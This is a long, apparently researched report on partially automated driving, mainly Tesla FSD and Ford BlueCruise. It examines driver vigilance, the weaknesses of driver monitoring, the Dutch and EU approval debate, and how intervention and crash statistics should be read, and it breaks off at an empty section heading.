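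### Does automation make driving less tiring?

Steering through traffic for hours is tiring, so a driver who is spared some of that work may have more energy to watch for hazards. Many owners value driver assistance for this reason, and they may well be right on a long motorway trip. The drivers in Navarro's study looked further ahead when they didn't have to steer.

Having too little to do can also make people sleepy. In the first Volvo experiment, three of the 30 drivers reported extreme sleepiness during a half-hour drive, and one of them fell asleep. Among drivers who got reminders, two of 76 reported extreme sleepiness. The study can't show whether the automation caused the sleepiness, because the numbers are small and nobody drove manually for comparison. Following another car on an empty track might have made some of these drivers sleepy even if they had been driving themselves.

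Both effects are probably real. Automation may help most when driving is demanding and do the most harm when driving is already dull, as it is on the empty highways at night where both Fords hit stopped cars.

### Can people learn to supervise?

Simply explaining the risk doesn't seem to be enough to teach drivers to supervise cars, though perhaps they could learn, as airlines train pilots to manage automation. The wartime radar observers were well trained, and the Volvo drivers had taken a class on the exact kind of failure they later faced. Krikorian's team had taught other people when to intervene. The operator in the Tempe crash, whose job was to supervise a test car, was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

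Regular experience of failure may work better. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with people who used the beta version of FSD. One driver was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at a crosswalk, and remembered thinking, "My car's gonna try to hit her, I know." When the light changed, the car did turn towards her. The same driver described having to grab the wheel when the car almost drove into a building. This is only an illustration, because people remember their predictions better when they come true, but the driver clearly did not expect the car to take care of everything.

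In laboratory studies, people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups, according to the National Research Council chapter. This suggests that drivers would benefit from practising takeovers repeatedly, not just reading about them. Bainbridge also recommended simulator practice for operators. She suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice on the job.

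Professional supervisors also have advantages that training can't give a car owner. An employer can select them, make them work in pairs and relieve them after half an hour, the point at which Mackworth's watchers needed a break. A manufacturer could still offer owners an afternoon in a simulator where the car fails every few minutes, but the laboratory results don't show whether the benefit would last through several months of driving in which nothing goes wrong.

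## Can driver monitoring keep drivers ready to act?

A car owner has no colleague to take over after half an hour, so manufacturers fit Level 2 cars with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether drivers are paying attention and alert them if not. The alerts are good at getting people to look up or touch the wheel, but it is much less clear that they keep people ready to brake for a stopped car.

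### How drivers change over a month

Some of the most useful evidence comes from studies that lend people a car and record what they do over several weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has run several, some with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

*Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* reports on 20 volunteers who drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. Some had only adaptive cruise control, and others also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers recorded when drivers took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics. They called this behavior disengagement from driving, a term that does not refer to the system switching off.

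After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show these signs of inattention as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. People steering by hand can hardly let go for more than a moment, so even occasional hands-off driving with automation produces a large ratio. The doubling is more worrying because the car hadn't changed, so the drivers' habits probably had.

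A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to 29 more people in groups of 10, 10 and 9. In the third and fourth weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but the pattern differed between groups. Some people became more distracted as they grew comfortable with the system, and others were more distracted with it from the start. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that the drivers were distracted 30% of the time they used the system.

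IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes another study, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through a force sensor in the steering wheel. They drove more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

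The warnings got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, but many quickly learned how long they had between reminders. The longer they used the system, the sooner they let go again after an alert stopped, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. IIHS president David Harkey said that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they are taught that this is what paying attention means.

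These studies are small, and people driving a borrowed car may not behave like owners. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so on quiet stretches of motorway, where they would have been more tempted to pick up a phone anyway. Still, the results fit several road studies cited by the NTSB, in which drivers using Level 2 systems looked away for longer and handled their devices more than manual drivers did.

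### Tesla's evidence that drivers stay attentive

Tesla reaches the opposite conclusion from a far larger dataset. Its *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence to support European approval, covers 513 million lane changes by FSD in North America. In the seven seconds before the lane change, the monitoring system issued a warning in 2.5% of cases and an eyes-on request in 0.6%. Tesla says this demonstrates "high driver attentiveness".

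The figures suggest that few drivers were staring at a phone for long periods just before a lane change. But a lack of alerts shows only that drivers stayed within the system's limits, which may be loose. The driver in San Antonio received his last alert eight seconds before the crash. If Ford had counted only alerts in the previous seven seconds, as Tesla did, it would have classed him as attentive. Even 2.5% of 513 million lane changes is about 13 million.

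Tesla also reports that drivers using FSD on highways had 67% fewer "fatigue events" than Tesla drivers without it. This would be an important result if confirmed, since long periods of monitoring can make people sleepy. However, Tesla says it can't control its fleet data for time of day, which strongly affects tiredness. If people use FSD more on daytime trips, they would look less tired whether or not the system helped.

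In a smaller analysis of lane changes in Europe, Tesla found that over 90% of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed the line. The drivers were using Tesla's engineering cars, and they probably knew the system's weaknesses better than an ordinary owner and had a professional reason to watch it.

### Checking hands and checking eyes

A steering-torque sensor measures the twisting force on the wheel. It is cheap, and glare and sunglasses are unlikely to interfere with it, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is paying attention. The system may warn a driver who is watching the road with a light grip on the wheel, but not one who tugs the wheel while reading a message. In 2017, the NTSB told manufacturers to find a better method.

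A camera can monitor the driver's eyes instead. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, it sits on the steering column. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the centre screen or the footwell. It classes the driver as attentive only when the gaze falls in the windshield zone. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the lower windshield.

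When the driver looks away, the Mach-E responds in steps:

1. After five seconds without a look at the road, it shows a visual alert. It also sounds a chime, unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the message appears.
2. If the first alert was only visual, the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, with continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel.
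4. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if the lines are not visible.

The last step could greatly benefit a driver who has fallen asleep or fainted. But hardly any distracted drivers will reach it, because a 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets the five-second timer. A driver who glanced up that briefly every five seconds would watch the road less than 4% of the time and never receive an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 168 metres between glances.

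Ford designed this camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. The Mach-E has a separate feature that checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only during manual steering. It was therefore unavailable during hands-free driving, when boredom was most likely to make drivers sleepy.

### The phone in the line of sight

After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB wanted to know whether a driver could look at a phone without triggering an alert. In November 2024, investigators put a man about the driver's height in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Michigan. They adjusted the seat and steering column to match the picture from the crash and gave him a phone to hold near the top of the wheel. Ford connected a display that showed how the software classified his gaze.

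When the driver looked at the phone, held either upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking through the windshield. It correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments when he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there. The error occurred because the camera faced him from below the top of the wheel and couldn't capture an object between the wheel and the windshield.

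The test used one person in a stationary car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in Philadelphia. It shows that the weakness exists, but not how often drivers exploit it. Some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring in other ways, and no alert schedule can prevent this by itself.

Despite these faults, the NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. Many cars on the road may therefore have weaker monitoring than the two that crashed.

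### What regulators and safety testers ask for

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Level 2 systems approved under UN Regulation 171 must monitor drivers with a camera and give escalating alerts, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, and IIHS set more detailed tests. The United States has no binding standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA and Ford in April to set out what it thinks such systems should do.

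| Source of the requirements | Force | What the monitoring should do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding for systems approved under it | Watch the driver by camera and escalate alerts; a look at the dashboard doesn't end an eyes-on request |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but needed for a top rating | Alert after three seconds of looking away, or after ten seconds in total within any 30; detect phone use |
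| IIHS | Voluntary rating | Track eyes and head accurately, detect a phone-sized object in the hand and resist attempts to defeat it |
| NTSB | Recommendation | Warn about accumulated short glances; distinguish the road from an object in front of it; time alerts to minimise looking away |

Euro NCAP's limit on accumulated glances deals with the main weakness in Ford's timer. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for one second. No single glance at the screen reaches three seconds, but after about 13 seconds the glances add up to ten seconds and the driver gets a warning. In the Mach-E, the same driver could continue indefinitely without a warning.

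Euro NCAP's count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A driver could still alternate 2.9 seconds on the screen with two seconds on the road, looking away 59% of the time without a warning. This is far from good supervision, but two seconds gives the driver a reasonable chance of noticing that a car ahead has stopped. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

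The NTSB gives no numerical limits, so NHTSA and manufacturers have to choose them. Stricter limits are not always better, because a driver who gets alerts while checking a mirror or looking for a junction may learn to treat them as a nuisance and clear them automatically, as the Autopilot drivers did.

Progress towards a US standard for driver monitoring has been slow. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. In July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to continue alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require suitable monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation.

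### Did Tesla's 2023 recall work?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars to curb misuse of Autopilot, and sent them a software update with more warnings and alerts. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. CarExpert reports that the agency found drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them.

Making stricter monitoring optional is a serious flaw in a remedy for misuse, because the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it, and attentive drivers who opt in have less to gain.

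Even the compulsory changes may have had a limited effect. The 14 drivers in the IIHS study already responded to most alerts within seconds, so more alerts of the same kind might mainly have produced more nudges. To find out whether the update prevented crashes, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates on similar roads before and after it. A few continuing crashes can't show whether it worked, because even a useful remedy wouldn't prevent every crash.

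Tesla has since moved from checking drivers' hands towards checking their eyes. It says FSD monitors drivers using camera and steering-torque data, with warnings that escalate to "Take Over Immediately" and then a controlled stop. American drivers can now use FSD hands-free at any speed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

A camera is probably better at catching a driver who is reading a phone. But it can't measure what a driver expects the car to do, and most of the Volvo employees who hit the obstacle in the 2018 test were looking at the road. A driver whose hands are off the wheel also has to put them back before steering. Whether the change makes drivers safer overall depends on how much distraction the camera prevents, which Tesla's count of alerts doesn't measure.

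### Why the Netherlands approved FSD

RDW gave FSD (Supervised) its first European approval on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of assessment. Driver monitoring was central to the decision. In the approved version, sensors check that drivers follow the rules about where they look and what they do with their hands. According to RDW, the system becomes temporarily unavailable if a driver is repeatedly inattentive.

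FSD didn't meet all of UN Regulation 171, so the approval relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle rules, which allows exemptions for new technology. Tesla requested permission for the system to do the following, under the regulation as it stood before the 2026 amendments:

- start manoeuvres by itself without requiring hands on the wheel, on highways and other roads, as long as a camera can monitor the driver
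- start a manoeuvre even if the system has judged the driver inattentive or is issuing a warning
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration
- sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic

The second request is the hardest to reconcile with supervision, because a driver looking at a phone can't check whether a lane change is safe. Tesla could argue that cancelling a manoeuvre isn't always safer, for example when the car's lane is about to end, but that would justify only a narrow exception, and Tesla asked for a general one. Its main evidence about attention, that a warning preceded 2.5% of lane changes, came from the North American monitoring system.

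RDW defended its decision in June, after Dutch members of parliament questioned the responsible minister. It said it had not relied solely on Tesla. Besides its 1,000 or more test runs, it had spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. Its data experts had checked how Tesla collected its figures and reviewed the statistics independently. The evidence included 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD.

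This substantial investigation rebuts the charge that RDW simply accepted a manufacturer's word. It is less convincing about how owners will behave, because RDW compared recent Teslas without FSD with test vehicles that had it. People driving test vehicles have reason to stay alert, whereas the IIHS studies suggest that an ordinary driver's habits can change within a month. RDW has at least allowed for this by requiring Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of annually.

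RDW also became more cautious about how FSD compares with its rivals. When it explained the approval, it wrote that strict monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June it called FSD "at least as safe". RDW described a comparison only of Teslas with and without FSD, which can't support either claim about systems from other carmakers, such as BMW or Ford.

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands with FSD, "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define "relevant". If it meant crashes with severe injuries, the result is encouraging but not surprising, because at the Swedish average of one such crash per 39 million km, the chance of having none in 24 million km would be about 54%.

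### Objections and the vote in Brussels

Other governments have objected mainly to speeding. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the driver's ability to set a speed above the limit. France raised concerns about speeding and driver attention. In July its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to allow FSD because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. France later allowed road tests, in which engineers from the French testing organisation UTAC are evaluating two Teslas themselves.

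Germany negotiated a compromise in which Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe and cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% in return for German support, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the highest setting from 45 to 33 km/h. But it wouldn't have prevented the speeding that johanna.be found in Brussels, which happened even with the offset at zero.

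The decision now lies with the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, a group of experts from the 27 member states. It discussed FSD in June and October without voting. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. When Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* described the delay on 2 December, the committee had still not voted. The agenda for the 15th lists a "possible vote", so the committee may postpone the decision again.

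Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries already allow the system, but they have only 28.6% of the population, according to Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026). Adding Germany would raise that to 47.1%, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4%, but Tesla would still be one country short. Governments that allow FSD at home can also vote against it in Brussels.

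A rejection would affect current users. According to TechCentral.ie, the Danish road authority says that the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and that the national approvals based on it would also end.

### Would shared steering work better than alerts?

Alerts are meant to regain drivers' attention after it has lapsed. Another approach is to give drivers something to do, so their attention is less likely to drift. The NTSB calls this promoting engagement by design and considers it stronger than telling drivers to concentrate.

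One way to keep drivers ready to act is to have them and the car steer together. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this in a simulator with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, so they could steer but not brake. They had to overtake slower vehicles and motorcycles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

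The experiment compared two kinds of automatic steering. With shared control, the driver and the automation could apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel the automation's steering and correct it continuously. With traded control, the automation handed over full control as soon as the driver applied more than a small force, and began to take over again after the driver had eased off for a second.

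Each person drove four times with each kind. Once on every drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. If the driver did nothing, the car would hit the motorcycle.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also kept a longer minimum time-to-collision with the motorcycle, but only by 0.35 standard deviations. Their hardest steering was gentler. These results support the idea that a driver who is already steering can correct an error sooner and with less force.

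The difference in reaction time probably overstates the benefit, because George and colleagues measured reactions differently in the two conditions. With shared control, they recorded when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and with traded control, when the driver gained control of the steering. Time-to-collision is a fairer comparison and matters more to the motorcyclist, but that difference was small and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

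The study also can't show that shared steering works better than alerts, because the researchers deliberately left audible warnings and takeover requests out of both conditions. They also told the drivers to expect failures, which came about every 100 seconds, roughly as often as the pointer skipped on Mackworth's clock. An owner may drive for months without a dangerous failure, and a method that works when failures come every two minutes might not work after months of boredom.

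Drivers who reacted later tended to report a stronger sense of control, so their own impressions were a poor guide to their performance. Some liked the gentle guidance of shared steering, but others felt that the wheel was pushing them into manoeuvres they didn't want, and one said this made them feel less responsible. A manufacturer would need to make the guidance strong enough for drivers to feel but easy to override.

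Evidence from owners is consistent with the simulator results. In a survey of 1,260 people who regularly used Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti or Tesla systems, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in nerve-racking situations. Lead author Alexandra Mueller gives a plausible explanation in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*: if the system switches off whenever the driver steers, people may hesitate to intervene because they will have to switch it on again. However, the survey did not observe behaviour, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways.

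Imperfect steering assistance may also help. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering let the car wander slightly within its lane but kept drivers more engaged, apparently because they could see and feel the steering's imperfections. In another study, drivers did more unrelated tasks with a manufacturer's newer system than with its older one, which steered for shorter periods without interruption. To keep drivers attentive, a manufacturer may therefore have to sell a system that feels slightly worse than its competitors'.

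Shared steering also helps only if drivers use it. BlueCruise allows small steering corrections, but neither driver in the fatal Ford crashes was making any, and hands-free mode did not require them to.

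## What do interventions tell us about safety?

An intervention shows that the driver wanted the car to do something else, but the car may not have been about to crash. Drivers take over to catch an exit, to pass a slow lorry, or because they don't want to wait to see whether the car will brake. Some interventions prevent crashes, but identifying them requires working out what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone.

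### One set of drives, four intervention rates

Wang and Zhou collected takeovers from 2,585 drives in many makes of car. The intervention rate calculated from these recordings can vary widely depending on what counts as an intervention.

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Average per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Any takeover | 16,446 | 6.4 |
| A takeover while keeping to a lane or following a car | 6,206 | 2.4 |
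| A takeover while closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 0.12 |
| The same, with time-to-collision below two seconds | About 130 | 0.05 |

The first rate is more than 100 times the last. None of the four rates is a good estimate for assisted driving in general, because the dataset leaves out drives on which nobody took over, and the last two rows count only cases selected for signs of danger. The 130 or so cases in the last row may not all be prevented crashes, since some of those cars may have been about to brake.

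### How to tell whether a driver prevented a crash

Suppose a car with its Level 2 system on is travelling towards a stopped van at 12 metres per second (27 mph), and the driver brakes when the van is 30 metres away. To find out whether braking prevented a crash, an engineer has to estimate what the car would have done over the next few seconds if the driver had not intervened.

The reconstruction has to start just before the driver's first action, because drivers often brake or steer before the system disengages. The engineer then looks up what the system was planning at that moment. If the system was planning to brake at 3 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 24 metres, six metres short of the van, so the driver did not prevent a collision. If it was planning to hold its speed, the car would have reached the van in 2.5 seconds.

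But a driving system keeps revising its plan, so it might still have braked later. To check, the engineer has to run the same software version on the recorded sensor data. This is difficult because the cameras filmed the road from a car that was slowing down, so the engineer has to generate the images they would have recorded from further ahead if the car hadn't slowed.

The engineer also has to simulate automatic emergency braking. If it had started braking at 8 metres per second squared 12 metres from the van, the car would have stopped with three metres to spare. If it had started six metres away, the car would have hit the van at about 15 mph. Other people's behaviour matters too, since the van might have pulled away. Because these assumptions are uncertain, the engineer should vary them over many runs of the reconstruction, which gives a probability, such as a collision in 70% of runs.

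Outsiders rarely have the data to work out what a car would have done if the driver hadn't stepped in. Wang and Zhou's clips include the planned speed and acceleration for some cars, but not the carmakers' internal data, and outsiders generally can't run a carmaker's software. Probably only Tesla could work out, for example, whether Lei Xing's car would have stopped at the railway crossing.

### Published intervention rates

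In 2024 AMCI, a vehicle-testing company, reported that FSD required an intervention about once every 13 miles. Agent009, in *Independent Test Reveals That Tesla FSD Requires Intervention Once Every 13 Miles*, reported this result and commented that FSD can run flawlessly in most situations, but that its occasional problems can become dangerous.

Required interventions are a narrower category than takeovers in general, but counting them still depends on the tester's judgement. Someone testing a car for publication will probably step in sooner than an owner who has seen it recover from the same mistake. The figure is also out of date, because Tesla has released several major software versions since then.

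Some newer tests count the car's errors instead of the driver's reactions. The Belgian testers measured the share of streets on which the car exceeded the speed limit, a measure that doesn't depend on how nervous the driver is. Tesla ran over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities and reports pass rates of 99.7% at crosswalks and 98.9% at roundabouts, with no safety-critical events. At the reported roundabout rate, a driver who goes through three roundabouts a day would still see about one failure a month.

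Tesla ran those tests itself, on routes it knew. According to Carrier Management, former employees told Reuters that the company had trained its software on the streets it would use for public robotaxi events. It may not have done this in Europe, but a fairer test would use routes the manufacturer doesn't know in advance.

Some owners log their drives on crowdsourced sites and mark which disengagements they consider critical. These logs can cover far more miles and more recent software than a professional test. But contributors are unusually enthusiastic, and they learn where the car fails. An owner who takes over every morning before a junction the car handles badly may not log the takeover as critical, and one who gives up on FSD after a fright stops contributing. Both make the average look better even if the software hasn't changed.

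Tesla has much better data than any of these groups. Two large screens in its Utah office showed the miles between interventions, and a former employee told Reuters that the number went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Tesla tells European regulators that disengagement rates have improved, but the study it cites covers driver fatigue and contains no disengagement rates.

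Even an accurate intervention rate is little help in estimating how often a car would crash without a driver. Teslas using FSD have a major collision about once every 5.3 million miles. If drivers intervened every 13 miles, they would intervene about 400,000 times for each major collision. Suppose one intervention in 1,000 prevented such a collision. Without a driver, the car would then crash about every 13,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. If drivers intervened just as often but only one intervention in 100,000 prevented a major collision, the car would crash about every million miles.

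### How often do Teslas crash with FSD on?

Crash rates measure how the car and driver perform together. Early in 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles of driving with FSD in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

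Tesla gave European regulators more detailed figures for January to October 2025, comparing North American Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas that had emergency braking and similar features.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
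| Main streets in towns | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |

Across all roads, Teslas using FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than with manual driving. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, where collisions are rarest, compared with 46% of manual miles. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 750 major collisions. The actual number was 382, or 49% fewer.

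This is the best published evidence in FSD's favour. With 382 collisions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less clear how much of it FSD caused.

### The claim that FSD is seven times safer

Tesla's public claims are larger. For much of 2025, its executives said FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and since November 2025 Tesla has claimed it is about seven times safer. Both figures compare Teslas with the average American vehicle.

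Tesla estimated the American average by dividing the total distance that Americans drive by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. Reuters' main objection is that many cars need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. The American average therefore includes crashes that wouldn't count as major for a Tesla.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, recalculated the ten-times comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The advantage shrank to about three times, and two other researchers agreed with his calculation. If the newer claim of seven times shrank in the same proportion, it would be a little over two. This correction may be slightly too large, because Tesla also counts collisions that set off only a seat-belt tensioner.

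The average Tesla is also newer, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle. Many older cars lack emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said it amounted to misleading marketing.

The federal data also don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla's data do, so Tesla assumed that American crashes divide between the two in the same proportion as crashes of manually driven Teslas. It estimated the average for minor collisions in a similar way, so these "U.S. averages" are partly based on Tesla data.

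Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it had already defended the method on its website. It says the tow-away data are the closest federal match to its own measure, which is hard to accept because the same data identify crashes in which airbags deployed. Its point about unreported crashes is stronger. Teslas report crashes automatically, whereas NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which makes ordinary drivers look safer than they are.

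Tesla also argues that manually driven Teslas are the most direct comparison, and that the American average only reinforces it. The comparison within Tesla's own fleet is better, but it supports a claim of about a twofold difference rather than a sevenfold one.

Landes reports in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that, in Europe, RDW approved FSD without publishing an independent analysis of crash rates. RDW says it reviewed Tesla's statistics independently, but outsiders can't check that review because they haven't seen it.

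### Who drives the difficult miles?

In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (November 2025), Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, also argued for comparing FSD with manually driven modern Teslas. He calculated an advantage for FSD of about 1.8 times, apparently for highways. But he doesn't trust even that figure, partly because drivers choose when to use FSD and probably use it on easier miles.

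An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that FSD makes no difference to safety, and that there are 0.25 major collisions per million miles on the 90% of miles that are easy and 2.5 per million on the other 10%, which are hard. If drivers use FSD for half of the easy miles and none of the hard ones, the collision rate is 0.25 with FSD and 0.66 with manual driving, which includes all the hard miles. FSD would therefore appear to prevent 62% of collisions.

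Interventions contribute to this bias. A driver who doesn't trust FSD at a busy junction takes over early and drives through it manually, so a crash there may count against manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather or the complexity of the situation. Comparing similar roads removes some of the bias, but the same road is much harder to drive in a snowstorm.

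Critics also object to Tesla's five-second window because the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. Koopman notes that drivers can take longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. But a crash still counts if FSD stays on while the driver is slow to react. Tesla's window excludes a crash only if FSD switched off more than five seconds before impact, for instance because the car handed control to a driver who then needed eight seconds to understand the situation.

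In the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied that involved braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This suggests that the five-second window misses few crashes into vehicles ahead, though it may miss more crashes of other kinds. Tesla could settle this by publishing its figures with both windows.

Missing data from severe crashes may be a bigger problem. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because of catastrophic damage to the car. Data can also be lost in crashes during manual driving, so the gaps don't necessarily favour FSD in a comparison. But they make the figures least reliable for the worst crashes, and Tesla doesn't publish a separate count of deaths.

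### What IIHS and insurance data show

Evidence on other makers is less favourable. In a 2024 study for IIHS, Cicchino compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. According to the NTSB, Cicchino found that the Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates after controlling for factors including headlights and visibility. IIHS concluded that such systems are mainly conveniences rather than safety features.

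The study covered older cars, BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Rogues from 2017 to 2019, so it can't rule out a benefit from newer systems. It also compared cars over all their miles, including those driven with the system off. If drivers use a Level 2 system for 10% of their miles and it halves the crash rate on those miles, the car's overall rate falls by only 5%. An effect that small, whether a benefit or a harm, could easily go undetected. Emergency braking is easier to evaluate because drivers usually leave it on.

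Insurance claims have the same limitation. Using IIHS data, Koopman describes Tesla's record on injury and medical claims as lacklustre. That counts against the idea that Teslas are exceptionally safe cars, but it is weak evidence about FSD. He estimates that FSD had covered only about 2,200 miles per equipped car by late 2025, so most claims probably came from driving without FSD.

General Motors makes a much stronger claim for Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. According to Koopman, GM claims zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, though he notes that at-fault crashes are only a subset of all crashes. Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features have a major collision about every 4.7 million highway miles, or about 150 per 700 million miles. GM's figure therefore probably depends a lot on how it assigns fault and which crashes it knows about.

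### What the Standing General Order misses

The Standing General Order should make it easier to compare manufacturers, because it applies to all of them. They have to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and at least one of the following applies:

- someone died or went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
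- a vehicle needed towing

Near-collisions don't qualify. If a driver stops a metre short of a child, the manufacturer has nothing to report.

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85% of the total. The next-highest carmaker filed 99, and Ford filed 35. These counts don't show that Teslas crash far more often, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Teslas notify the company automatically, and those notifications were the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's cars don't transmit whether an airbag deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB contacted it about a month afterwards.

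The NTSB concludes that manufacturers probably under-report crashes with Level 2 systems. Automatic notification may not fully explain why Tesla reports more crashes than other carmakers, because the 17% of its reports that came from other sources still number about 415, four times the next carmaker's total. Tesla drivers may also use their systems for more miles or on harder roads, and their crashes may attract more publicity.

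Mileage would help separate these explanations, but manufacturers don't have to report it. In a June letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require it, along with reports of traffic violations and dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash. They also complained that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential.

NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. That purpose is reasonable, since nine crashes in poor visibility were enough to justify a closer investigation of FSD. But people will compare companies anyway, and without mileage data, the company that detects its crashes best can look the most dangerous.

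The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also wants the cars' data recorders to store whether the system was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received, and any faults. In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing, and investigators needed Ford's help even to establish that the system was on. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the period that recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but it didn't require them to store data about automation.

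Even better crash recorders would miss most near-collisions. As Tesla summarises the US rule, a collision event begins when a restraint deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Very hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, changes the speed by only 4.3 km/h in that time. To study near-collisions, regulators would need recorders that also respond to hard braking and swerving, and that save the driver-assistance system's planned actions.

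### What can a perfect record show?

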